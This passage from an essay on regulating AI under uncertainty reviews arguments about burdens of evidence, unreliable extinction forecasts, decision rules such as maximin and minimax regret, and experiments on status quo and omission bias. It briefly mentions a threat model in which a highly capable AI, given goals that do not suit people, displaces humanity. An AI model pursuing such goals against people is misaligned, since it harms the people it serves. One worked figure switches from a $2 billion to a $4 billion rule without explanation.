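Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that their proposals would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding steps, but this is less reassuring for a smaller company that has promised nothing. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to inform policy. But most of their proposals would collect evidence of danger, and few would record what people gain from AI or lose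 when a product is delayed. A government that gathers one kind of evidence more thoroughly than the other may end up regulating too much, just as missing evidence now leads it to regulate too little.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors want a high standard of evidence only for policies that are hard to reverse. They also call for a registry of models and for incident reports, but do not say how regulators should bring these about. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco companies and opponents of climate policy used demands for more proof to delay regulation, and that Bommasani's article did not list the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. These are good reasons to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The remaining dispute is whether to require companies to provide the evidence or hope that they volunteer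 it.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) goes further in the same direction. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to spend as much as necessary on becoming able to regulate it well. They argue that AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. They add that a technology with military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

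The last assumption matters most, because it means the option to regulate later does not stay open by itself. At a 5% probability of disaster, the $2 billion rule gained $2 billion, but it would have gained nothing if it had prevented 40% of the loss instead of 80%. An agency set up in an emergency might be able to write only the weaker rule. A government that saves the cost of the agency and plans to act when the danger is clear may find nothing worth doing by then.

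Winter and Bullock recommend higher pay for technical staff, government testing of models, better security against theft, and reports from companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want agencies to be able to update the definitions in AI laws. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million.

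Their approach counts against some forms of deregulation as well as strict rules. A law that forbids regulation for ten years is a commitment that can remove options, just as a premature rule can. They opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023) and would be unlikely to repeal the ban or replace it with federal rules. In their view, Congress should override state laws after it has decided on a federal approach.

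They expect the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that testing and reporting give officials little power to abuse. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could turn those against its opponents. This reply is persuasive for reporting and hiring, but less so for flexible definitions, since an agency that can decide which companies a law covers has considerable power over them.

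Their argument about money is looser. They say that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost of a measure many times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect and on the chance that the measure makes things worse, a risk they mention but do not weigh. An "almost unlimited" budget also gives an official no way to choose between two good projects.

The larger risk is that the warning comes too late. Better testing and expert staff make a government more likely to get information and be able to use it, but they do little to limit the damage in the meantime. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if serious dangers appear. Among other tools, they suggest if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a certain test of dangerous ability. The government drafts and debates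 the rule in advance, but it still has to choose an event that it can detect and that happens early enough for the rule to help.

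## Does the lack of a reliable probability favour doing nothing?

Expected-cost calculations need a probability of harm, or at least a few candidates, and for some hazards people cannot agree on even a rough figure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a rise in questions about such numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. If she is right, some people would leave the rules alone until somebody produces a better number, while others would prepare for the worst case.

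### Unreliable forecasts and the burden of evidence

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such figures. An insurer can justify a figure for car accidents by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can count small asteroid impacts, extrapolate to larger ones, and use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, because nothing similar has happened and nobody has a dependable theory of how it would happen.

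That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of a group of forecasters with strong records put it at 1% or less.

A good forecasting record on other subjects doesn't show whom to believe about a rare danger. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that one would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a standard scoring method would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two is better.

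Defenders of forecasting answer that a number is clearer than a word. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but a reader cannot tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion. People can also forecast unusual events. On 11 February 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 70%, and the invasion began thirteen days later. But that forecast could be checked within weeks, whereas nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction. Forecasts of warning signs are more useful because people can check them and a government can plan around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting milestones, such as how AI affects jobs.

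*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that extinction by AI is less unprecedented than some claim. Forecasters can split it into steps: people build an extremely capable AI, fail to give it goals that suit them, and then die out, as other species have when a more capable one displaced them. Each step has some precedent, since humans have raised the extinction rate to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Forecasters can then multiply the probabilities of the steps.

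The precedents help people argue about each step, but the product of vague estimates is still vague. If each of the three probabilities could be anything from 10% to 90%, their product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. Curtiss's similar chain of estimates for the DNA hazard in 1976 was more useful because laboratories could test one of them.

It is also unclear which probability people are estimating. The cost-loss formula requires the chance of disaster without the new rule and the share of the loss that the rule would prevent. Someone who says "3%" has probably allowed for the precautions that companies and governments will take. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophic impact would be about zero, but that would be a poor reason to stop preparing to deflect them.

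Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to say that nobody can defend an estimate of 3% against one of 1%. Their case against restricting AI also needs a claim about who has to justify what. They argue in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom must defend their estimates. "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric," they write, so they looked mainly for reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. This relies on the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Gaus defends a similar principle.

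A person can doubt the forecasts without presuming against regulation, and vice versa. The scientists and activists at Wingspread would have agreed that nobody could calculate many risks, but they put the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. A libertarian could trust the forecasts completely and still demand overwhelming benefits before restricting anyone. Unreliable forecasts therefore favour inaction only if there is already a presumption against regulating.

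Tokson also objects to the presumption. He argues that if a state could never limit freedom on the basis of contested beliefs, a great many existing laws would be invalid. Governments have acted on pandemics and climate change before anyone could calculate the danger precisely. He accepts that excessive costs may make a particular rule a bad idea, but not that uncertainty is a sufficient reason to reject it.

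Narayanan and Kapoor do not, however, recommend doing nothing. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. Another reader asked how they could be confident of that if the danger is so hard to predict. They later argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that restrictions would leave powerful AI in a few hands, so that one leak or failure could defeat the whole defence. That argument is also a prediction about something unprecedented, and people who doubt forecasts of extinction should treat it with similar care.

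In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that nobody can base policy on these probabilities, and add that the effects of every choice, "including inaction", could be good or bad and are uncertain in size. They recommend "no regret" policies, such as reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They separate these from policies that would help in one future and do harm in another, such as encouraging companies to release AI models that anyone can download and modify.

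By May 2026 they had made their position on precaution more precise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say that "the justification needs to be stronger" when a government acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. They ask for an even stronger justification if the restriction falls on people who would not cause the harm, or if it bypasses the usual democratic process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. So they presume against restrictions, but not in favour of keeping things as they are.

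### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. The writer Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that "we should take the plunge".

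Alexander looked for a better argument behind this one. Perhaps new inventions are likely to be safe, since people have made about a hundred major ones since they began farming and none has killed everybody. But he also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species of early human appeared, and says that each time it wiped out its predecessor. The record is reassuring or alarming depending on whether AI belongs with the inventions or with the more intelligent species, and we can't tell which from the record.

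Extinction is not necessarily unlikely just because it is one of many possible futures. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, or they might be long dead. Listing a hundred such possibilities does not show that the chance of an attack is 1%, because nothing makes them equally likely, and a more imaginative person could list two hundred.

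A third version treats anything unproven as false. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of Covid-19, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the absence of evidence meant very little.

A person can also commit the fallacy in reverse, by concluding that disaster is likely because nobody knows what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid both versions. They say they largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular probabilities lack support.

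Alexander advises a person with no information to say 50%, as with the nonsense question of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This is a version of the principle of insufficient reason, which tells people to treat outcomes as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. At a 50% chance of disaster, the $2 billion rule is better than inaction by $38 billion. But the chance depends on how people divide up the possibilities. It is two-thirds if they list "no disaster", "disaster within ten years" and "disaster later", and a quarter if they list "useless", "useful", "very useful" and "dangerous". Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because someone with no reason to favour any outcome has no reason to think the odds are equal either.

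### Preparing for the worst case

Decision theorists have also developed methods that need no probabilities, only a list of the possible situations and the cost of each option in each one. In the $2 billion example, the technology is either harmless or dangerous. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option in the same situation.

| Option | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Highest cost | Largest regret |
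|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | $0 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $78 billion |
| The rule | $2 billion | $22 billion | $22 billion | $2 billion |

Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome costs $100 billion under inaction and $22 billion under the rule, so the government adopts the rule. Tokson recommends this method for AI. He argues that if a rule reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify the costs and benefits, adopting it is better than waiting until somebody can.

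The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, supports maximin with an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to take the second. Gardiner relies on the conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what a gamble might add, and the gamble could end in something unacceptable. The $2 billion rule comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since adopting it means giving up little and may prevent a very large loss.

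Maximin becomes a problem when the precaution is expensive. Suppose the rule cost $79 billion instead of $2 billion. Its worst outcome would cost $99 billion, so a government using maximin would still adopt it, even though the rule has a lower expected cost than inaction only if the chance of disaster is above 98.75%. A government that uses maximin to avoid naming a probability is still acting as if the disaster were certain.

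Maximin also ignores what people might gain. Suppose the technology would bring $500 billion in benefits if it proved harmless, and the rule would block all of them. Permitting the technology leaves the country either $500 billion better off or $100 billion worse off, while the rule leaves it either $2 billion or $22 billion worse off. A government using maximin compares only the worst outcomes, losses of $100 billion and $22 billion, so it adopts the rule and would do the same if the possible benefit were $5 trillion.

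Many economists object that only a person with unlimited fear of risk would choose like this. Sunstein thinks the objection fails because it relies on probabilities, and the method is for situations without them. Some of those economists reply that there are no such situations, since people's choices always reveal how likely they think things are. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also reveal such judgements, about cars and strange noises, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds.

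He agrees, though, that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually say that a probability lies between two figures. A government that puts the chance of disaster between 0.1% and 10% can apply maximin to that range by assuming 10%. Inaction then has an expected cost of $10 billion. The $4 billion rule is still cheaper, but if it cost $79 billion it would now be far more expensive than inaction.

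Sunstein would use maximin only when one option's worst case is much worse than the others' and avoiding it does not mean giving up something very large. He imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely dangers. Officials can judge both conditions without exact probabilities, but they still need a rough sense of likelihood. Gardiner, for instance, applies maximin only to realistic threats, and Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has made a judgement about its probability.

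Maximin also does not rank the two options when they have the same worst case, so Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle still applies.

### Keeping regret small

Under minimax regret, a government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If it adopts the $2 billion rule and the technology proves harmless, its regret is $2 billion. If it does nothing and the technology proves dangerous, its regret is $78 billion. It therefore adopts the rule.

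Unlike maximin, this method counts lost benefits. In the example with $500 billion at stake, banning a harmless technology has a regret of $502 billion and permitting a harmful one has a regret of $78 billion, so the government permits the technology. The method also sets a lower limit than maximin does on what a rule can cost. With no information about the probability of disaster, a government using it would adopt a rule that prevents 80% of a $100 billion loss only if the rule cost less than $40 billion, the same limit as if the probability were 50%.

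Minimax regret becomes more moderate when people can give a range for the probability. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a doctor who must either watch a patient or treat them aggressively, and who knows only that the chance of illness lies between two figures. To minimise the largest regret, the doctor should treat if the midpoint of the range is above the usual threshold. The same test applies to the $2 billion rule. The midpoint of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which is above the 2.5% threshold, so the government adopts the rule. If the range were 0.1% to 4%, the midpoint would be 2.05% and the government would not adopt it. Under maximin, the government would plan for the 4% chance and adopt the rule.

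A government would also use the midpoint if it gave the two ends of the range equal weight, but here nobody has to claim that they are equally likely to be right. The drawback is that only the ends of the range count. If ninety-nine experts say 1% and one says 10%, the top of the range is 10%, just as it would be if half of them said 10%.

A more surprising objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the government also considers a crash programme to spread the technology everywhere at once, which would gain $90 billion if the technology is harmless and lose $300 billion if it is dangerous. Nobody using minimax regret would choose the programme, since its largest regret is $278 billion. But it raises the best possible outcome in the harmless case to a gain of $90 billion, so inaction now has a regret of $90 billion there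 and the rule has a regret of $92 billion. These are now the largest regrets for each, so the government switches from the rule to inaction, although neither option has changed. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result, and lobbyists could exploit this.

### Possibilities that count a little, and possibilities nobody has listed

Both methods treat a situation as either possible or impossible, so a remote danger counts as much as an obvious one. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each situation a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possible situations. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1.

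The idea works well with regret. If "harmless" has a weight of 1, the rule's weighted regret is $2 billion and inaction's is $78 billion multiplied by the weight on "dangerous". The government should adopt the rule if that weight is more than 1/39, or about 2.6%. The expected costs are equal at the same ratio, odds of 2 to 78, so in this simple case the weights function much like probabilities.

Maximin works badly when situations are weighted. Suppose policy A yields a benefit of 8 in one situation and 5 in another, while policy B yields 6 in both. With a weight of one half on the first situation, A scores 4 and 5, and B scores 3 and 6. A has the better worst score, so the government chooses A. If the government then raises the weight to 1, A scores 8 and 5 while B scores 6 and 6, so it switches to B because it has become surer of the situation in which A is better. Dominitz and Manski consider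 such behaviour unreasonable and recommend regret instead.

Dominitz and Manski also add a catch-all entry for whatever nobody has thought of. Manski and other researchers had earlier used minimax regret to compare climate policies, assuming that one of six prominent climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski now say that this assumption is unjustified and that the truth may lie outside every existing model. Nobody can put a figure on the cost of a surprise, but people may be able to set limits on it.

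Suppose that "dangerous" has a weight of only 2%. Inaction's weighted regret is $1.56 billion, less than the rule's $2 billion, so the government does not adopt the rule. Now suppose the government also gives a weight of 10% to possibilities it has not listed, and thinks that having no rule might then cost up to $50 billion more than having one. Inaction's weighted regret rises to $5 billion, and the government adopts the rule. This reasoning is a fairly exact version of the precautionary principle. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, say that the principle applies when people understand one option well and the other may bring surprises, most of them unpleasant.

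The result depends on where the surprises come from. If the rule could also go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen, and might be $60 billion worse than having no rule, its weighted regret becomes $6 billion and the government does not adopt it after all. People who appeal to unknown dangers therefore have to explain why a new technology is more likely than a new regulation to bring them. That is often plausible, for instance when officials have used the same kind of rule elsewhere, but ignorance alone does not establish it.

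### Keeping whatever is in place

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a decision rule that favours the status quo. A person who cannot settle on one probability considers a range of them, and should give up their present position only if the alternative is better at every probability in the range. Otherwise they stay where they are, which Bewley called inertia.

Suppose again that the chance of disaster could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Inaction has a lower expected cost than the rule at the bottom of that range but a higher one at the top, so a government that doesn't already have the rule doesn't adopt it.

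This is the best formal argument that the lack of a reliable probability favours doing nothing, but doing nothing can mean keeping a rule. If the rule is already in force and repealing it would save the whole $2 billion, repeal would be cheaper at a probability of 0.1% and more expensive at 10%, so the government keeps the rule. The table gives the highest cost at which a government would have the rule under each method, if the rule prevents 80% of a $100 billion loss and the probability still ranges from 0.1% to 10%.

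| Method | If there is no rule yet | If the rule is already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Minimax regret | About $4 billion | About $4 billion |
| Bewley's inertia | $0.08 billion | $8 billion |

With inertia, the highest acceptable cost is a hundred times greater for an existing rule than for a new one, even though the hazard and the evidence are the same in both columns. The method therefore resembles the Supreme Court's presumption in *State Farm* against changes in current policy, not a presumption against regulation.

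Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help across a range of estimates works in a similar way. A new policy has to be worth having even at the lowest estimate, so in this example it must cost less than $80 million. Requiring incident reports might pass, but the test would exclude most serious protection against a danger that some informed people put at 10%. Widening the range makes the test stricter. Opponents of a new rule need only one credible low estimate to block it, while defenders of an old rule need only one credible high estimate to keep it.

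One advantage of inertia for governments is that it keeps policy steady until the evidence clearly favours a change. If the best estimate keeps crossing the 2.5% threshold, officials who follow expected cost might adopt the rule one year and repeal it the next, and companies would pay for each reversal.

But keeping the status quo unless a change is better at every probability can also preserve waste. Suppose that two technologies have the same unknown chance of disaster and the same possible damage. A rule on the first costs $3 billion and is in force, while an equally effective rule on the second would cost $2 billion and is not. Neither repealing the first rule nor adopting the second is cheaper at every probability, so a government that considers them one at a time does neither. Making both changes together would save $1 billion whatever the probability is. A government that used Bewley's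 method to compare the two packages would make the exchange, but agencies usually consider one rule at a time.

The method's result also depends on what counts as the status quo. In Cambridge in 1976, the method would have let Harvard build its laboratory if the status quo was the law at the time. If the status quo was the state of the world at the time, the method would have blocked the laboratory unless building it was better at every probability.

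### Tiny chances of enormous losses

People who distrust these methods may prefer expected cost even when the probabilities are rough, but it also has a weakness, because the threshold probability, C/(eL), falls as the possible loss grows. For the $2 billion rule, the threshold is 2.5% if the disaster would cost $100 billion and 0.0025% if it would cost $100 trillion. If someone counts everyone who might ever live and puts the loss at $100 quintillion, a chance of one in forty billion is enough to justify the rule. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of something enormous outweighs every ordinary consideration.

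Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's argument for belief in God, in which any chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. They think it leads some people to believe that AI risk should be society's top priority. Bostrom illustrated the absurdity in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day, and whenever Pascal doubts him, he promises more.

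Huge possible losses can be cited on either side, because a rule on AI might also delay an invention that would have saved humanity from a different extinction. If both losses are enormous, the choice depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either well enough to say. Pascal's wager faces the same objection, that a different god might punish belief. The objection means that a huge possible loss does not automatically justify precaution, but it does not justify inaction either.

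One remedy is to limit how bad any loss can be, as Weitzman did when he set a floor under how poor people could become, but the answer then depends on the limit. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But if 100,000 companies each impose a one-in-two-million risk of the same catastrophe, every company falls below the cutoff even though the combined risk is about 5%. The cutoff therefore has to apply to the total, and somebody has to decide which risks to include.

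Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory has an unwelcome implication. It must sometimes give up a sure good for a tiny chance of something vast, sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Avoiding probabilities doesn't help much either. Under maximin, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-trillion chance counts in full as long as it is on the list of possible outcomes.

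Fanaticism is a reason to distrust conclusions that rest on minute probabilities, but most of the probabilities in the AI debate are not minute. Narayanan and Kapoor extend their warning to a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill billions of people, because even that would justify drastic policies. But people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any year, and Jones arrived at large budgets for AI safety while assuming a 1% risk and counting only people alive today. The stronger objection is that nobody can support the 1% figure well, but a government can allow for that without setting the risk to zero. If it gives the 1% estimate a one-in-ten chance of being right, and assumes there is otherwise no danger, it should use 0.1%, which is below the third of 1% at which spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's main case. If it gives the estimate an even chance,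 it should use 0.5%, and some spending is worthwhile.

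## Do people and governments err more often by acting or by not acting?

Officials who compare expected costs may prefer one kind of mistake to the other before they see any figures. A decision to leave the rules alone deserves a second look if officials tend to choose inaction even when it costs more, and a new rule deserves one if they tend to regulate too readily. Psychologists have tested for both tendencies in experiments. The history of regulation also provides evidence, but it is harder to interpret.

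### Preferring what is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 economics students a questionnaire in which they played an individual, a manager or a government official. Some read a neutral list of options, and others read the same list with one option described as the present arrangement. In one question, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. 18% of the students chose to spend 70% on cars when none of the four possible divisions was described as the current one, and 52% chose it when the commission already divided its money that way. Across all the questions, if half the students would choose an option from a neutral list of two, about 59% would choose it when it was the status quo.

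In another question, students acted as a water commissioner dividing water between a town and farmers during a drought. The previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. The students' average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. These averages rose about a quarter as much as the previous allocation did, although every version described the same demand for water.

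Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The effect reappeared in three of them. It was strongest for the safety budget, where the odds of choosing a particular division of the money were at least roughly two and a half times as high when that division was the current one as when another was. It was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because changing a colour is free and the result is certain, whereas people imagining a job change may think of moving house and losing friends, even if the question doesn't mention them.

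Some apparent status quo bias may reflect real switching costs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied Harvard employees, who could change their health insurance every year. In 1986 about 10% of new employees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 31% of those who had joined earlier, and fewer than 4% of all employees changed plans. Changing could mean giving up a trusted doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let people keep their choice of doctor, 466 of its members moved to it within a year. But switching costs cannot explain everything. University teachers could change the split of their future pension contributions between bonds and shares for free, yet only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so.

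People may also take an existing arrangement as advice. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis, pools the results of experiments on defaults, the options that apply unless people choose something else. It found that the effects vary widely and that several experiments showed none. It also found that defaults work less well in environmental matters and better when people see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The students who kept the highway budget may have assumed that the commission had a reason for it. A new minister may assume the same about an old regulation, and whether the minister is right depends on whether anybody has checked the regulation since.

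### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so an experiment in which people stick to it doesn't show whether they prefer the status quo or inaction. The psychologists Ritov and Baron separated the two preferences by asking people whether they would act to prevent a change. They found that people were reluctant to act rather than attached to the present state. A government with the same reluctance would let a new technology transform a city rather than pass a law to prevent it.

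Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. They asked people for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who followed Zeckhauser's maxim and weighted both kinds of death equally would accept any rate below 10 per 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5. For a law requiring vaccination it was 5.75, so people applied much the same standard to the law as to their own child. They counted a death from the vaccine as roughly 1.8 times as bad as a death from the flu, which would be a presumption with a *k* of 1.8.

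Only 20 people took part in that experiment, and individual results varied widely around the average. Most participants in Ritov and Baron's studies showed no bias, although Ritov and Baron thought the substantial minority who did could still influence public policy.

Ritov and Baron also changed the story while keeping the death rates the same. When some vaccinated children would die because the vaccine failed, rather than from its side effects, people accepted a rate of about 7, evidently because they were more willing to accept deaths that the vaccine didn't cause. In another version, a small group of children was especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but no test could identify them. The average child's risk was unchanged, yet the acceptable rate fell to about 4.5, and to just over 3 when the story gave a chemical explanation for the vulnerability. Knowing that some information was missing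 made people hold back, even though nobody could obtain it. Officials may similarly wait for more research on a hazard when none is under way.

Critics dispute how much of this is a general preference for inaction. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried equal risks. A clear majority chose to vaccinate. People seemed to choose the option they expected to regret less, which led some to vaccinate and others not to. Connolly and Reb also argue that earlier studies measured choices in a way that could make a majority look opposed to vaccination when it wasn't.

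In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues tried to test omission bias in real choices about the whooping cough vaccine. They mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against it. Later researchers took the results as a sign that the laboratory findings carry over to real life, but readers of a magazine that covers the dispute may not resemble other parents.

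The evidence is firmer for moral judgements. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed 313 Americans a story about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. People judged the recommendation more immoral, by a little less than half the typical spread in ratings. But they expected more regret after silence than after the recommendation, the reverse of what earlier research on regret had suggested.

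*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of about the same size, though the plausible range ran from very small to large. The effect was stronger when people judged blame than when they made decisions. There was some sign that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

These results don't prove that the participants made a mistake. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will give the "biased" answer on purpose. Ritov and Baron answer that if a person must either kill five people or let ten die, all picked at random from the same population, each member of that population would want the person to act. They also point out that any regret about acting belongs to the person who decides, not to those who die. Their reply applies more strongly to officials who choose rules for a whole population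 than to a parent, though it doesn't settle whether the state may use people in this way.

Omission bias doesn't always favour leaving a technology unregulated. Ritov and Baron cite research in which people with responsibility for others leaned towards acting. The effect also depends on what happens if officials do nothing. Reluctance to act would lead them to restrict new medicines too much, because medicines need approval before they can be sold, and consumer gadgets too little, because gadgets usually don't.

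*The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) uses omission bias to help explain why people apply the precautionary principle unevenly. People campaigning against a pesticide, for example, may count its harm to bees but ignore the harm a ban might cause, as well as habitat loss and disease, which also kill bees. In this account, the effect of the bias depends partly on whether a person sides with the industry or against it.

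### The machine that might break

Vaccination stories mix the choice between acting and waiting with strong feelings about children and medicine. Tan and Basten's *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?* removed most of those feelings by using an imaginary machine. In the study, 180 students at a Chinese university each played 20 rounds for real money. The machine earned 1 yuan per stage. Its chance of breaking down, shown on screen, rose by a random amount at each stage. The player could pay 1 yuan to end the round safely, or wait and risk a breakdown that cost several times more.

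The best strategy follows from comparing paying now with paying one stage later. At stage *s*, paying now leaves the player with *s* − 1 yuan. Waiting and then paying leaves *s* yuan if the machine survives, and *s* minus the loss if it breaks. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of a breakdown multiplied by the loss is less than 1 yuan, so the threshold probability is 1 divided by the loss, as in the cost-loss model.

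Tan and Basten varied the loss across three groups totaling 108 students. The table compares the students' play with the best strategy on the same machines.

| Loss from a breakdown | Best threshold | Threshold players used | Rounds ending in breakdown: best strategy | Rounds ending in breakdown: players | Average earnings: best strategy | Average earnings: players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
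| 4 yuan | 25% | 17.3% | 72% | 54% | 3.97 yuan | 3.62 yuan |
| 6 yuan | 17% | 15.8% | 43% | 45% | 2.81 yuan | 2.64 yuan |
| 10 yuan | 10% | 14.9% | 18% | 40% | 1.62 yuan | 1.05 yuan |

Players facing the small loss paid too early, and those facing the large loss paid too late. The best threshold fell by 15 percentage points as the loss grew, but the players' threshold fell by only about 2.4. Acting too late cost players 35% of what they could have earned, and acting too early cost 9%. Tan and Basten could calculate a player's threshold only for rounds in which the player paid before the machine broke, so the calculated thresholds probably understate how much risk players were willing to take.

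The other two groups, with 72 students, had a loss of 4 yuan and a machine that could deteriorate two or three times as fast. The best threshold was still 25%, but the players' thresholds rose to about 24% and 27%. They were responding to how long the round had lasted as well as to the risk on the screen. In a further experiment, the chance of a breakdown stayed at 10% and the losses were small enough that nobody should have paid. Players still paid in 24% of rounds when the loss was 4 yuan and in 33% when it was 6. Practice didn't correct this kind of mistake in the main experiment, where players became more inclined to pay as the rounds went by, including those who were already paying too early.

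Tan and Basten tested several explanations for the players' choices and found that anticipated regret was the best single one. Players seemed to dislike the thought of stopping a machine that would have gone on earning, or of paying for a breakdown they could have avoided. An explanation that combined regret with an extra dislike of losses and distorted views of probability fitted the choices better still.

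A government is in a very different position. The students knew the exact probability, played the game 20 times and bore all the costs themselves. A minister may have no reliable probability and face the choice only once, while other people bear the consequences of a mistake. Ministers also have analysts who can work out a threshold for them. The largest loss in the game was ten times the price of prevention, compared with fifty times in the $2 billion example, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a catastrophe.

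Expertise alone may not be enough, however. Tan and Basten repeated the game with 39 researchers and practitioners at a workshop on machine maintenance. Their average choices did not differ significantly between the small and large losses, although they played without pay and in groups of only seven or eight. The finding to look for in government is thus one standard of evidence applied to hazards of very different sizes, rather than a general preference for inaction.

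The way officials use science shows signs of this. Kaivanto and Kwon note that researchers conventionally call a result significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. That convention limits false alarms to the same rate however much harm a missed effect would do. A regulator who waits for a significant result before acting on a possible epidemic is using a threshold that doesn't depend on how large the epidemic could be.

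### Warnings that governments ignored

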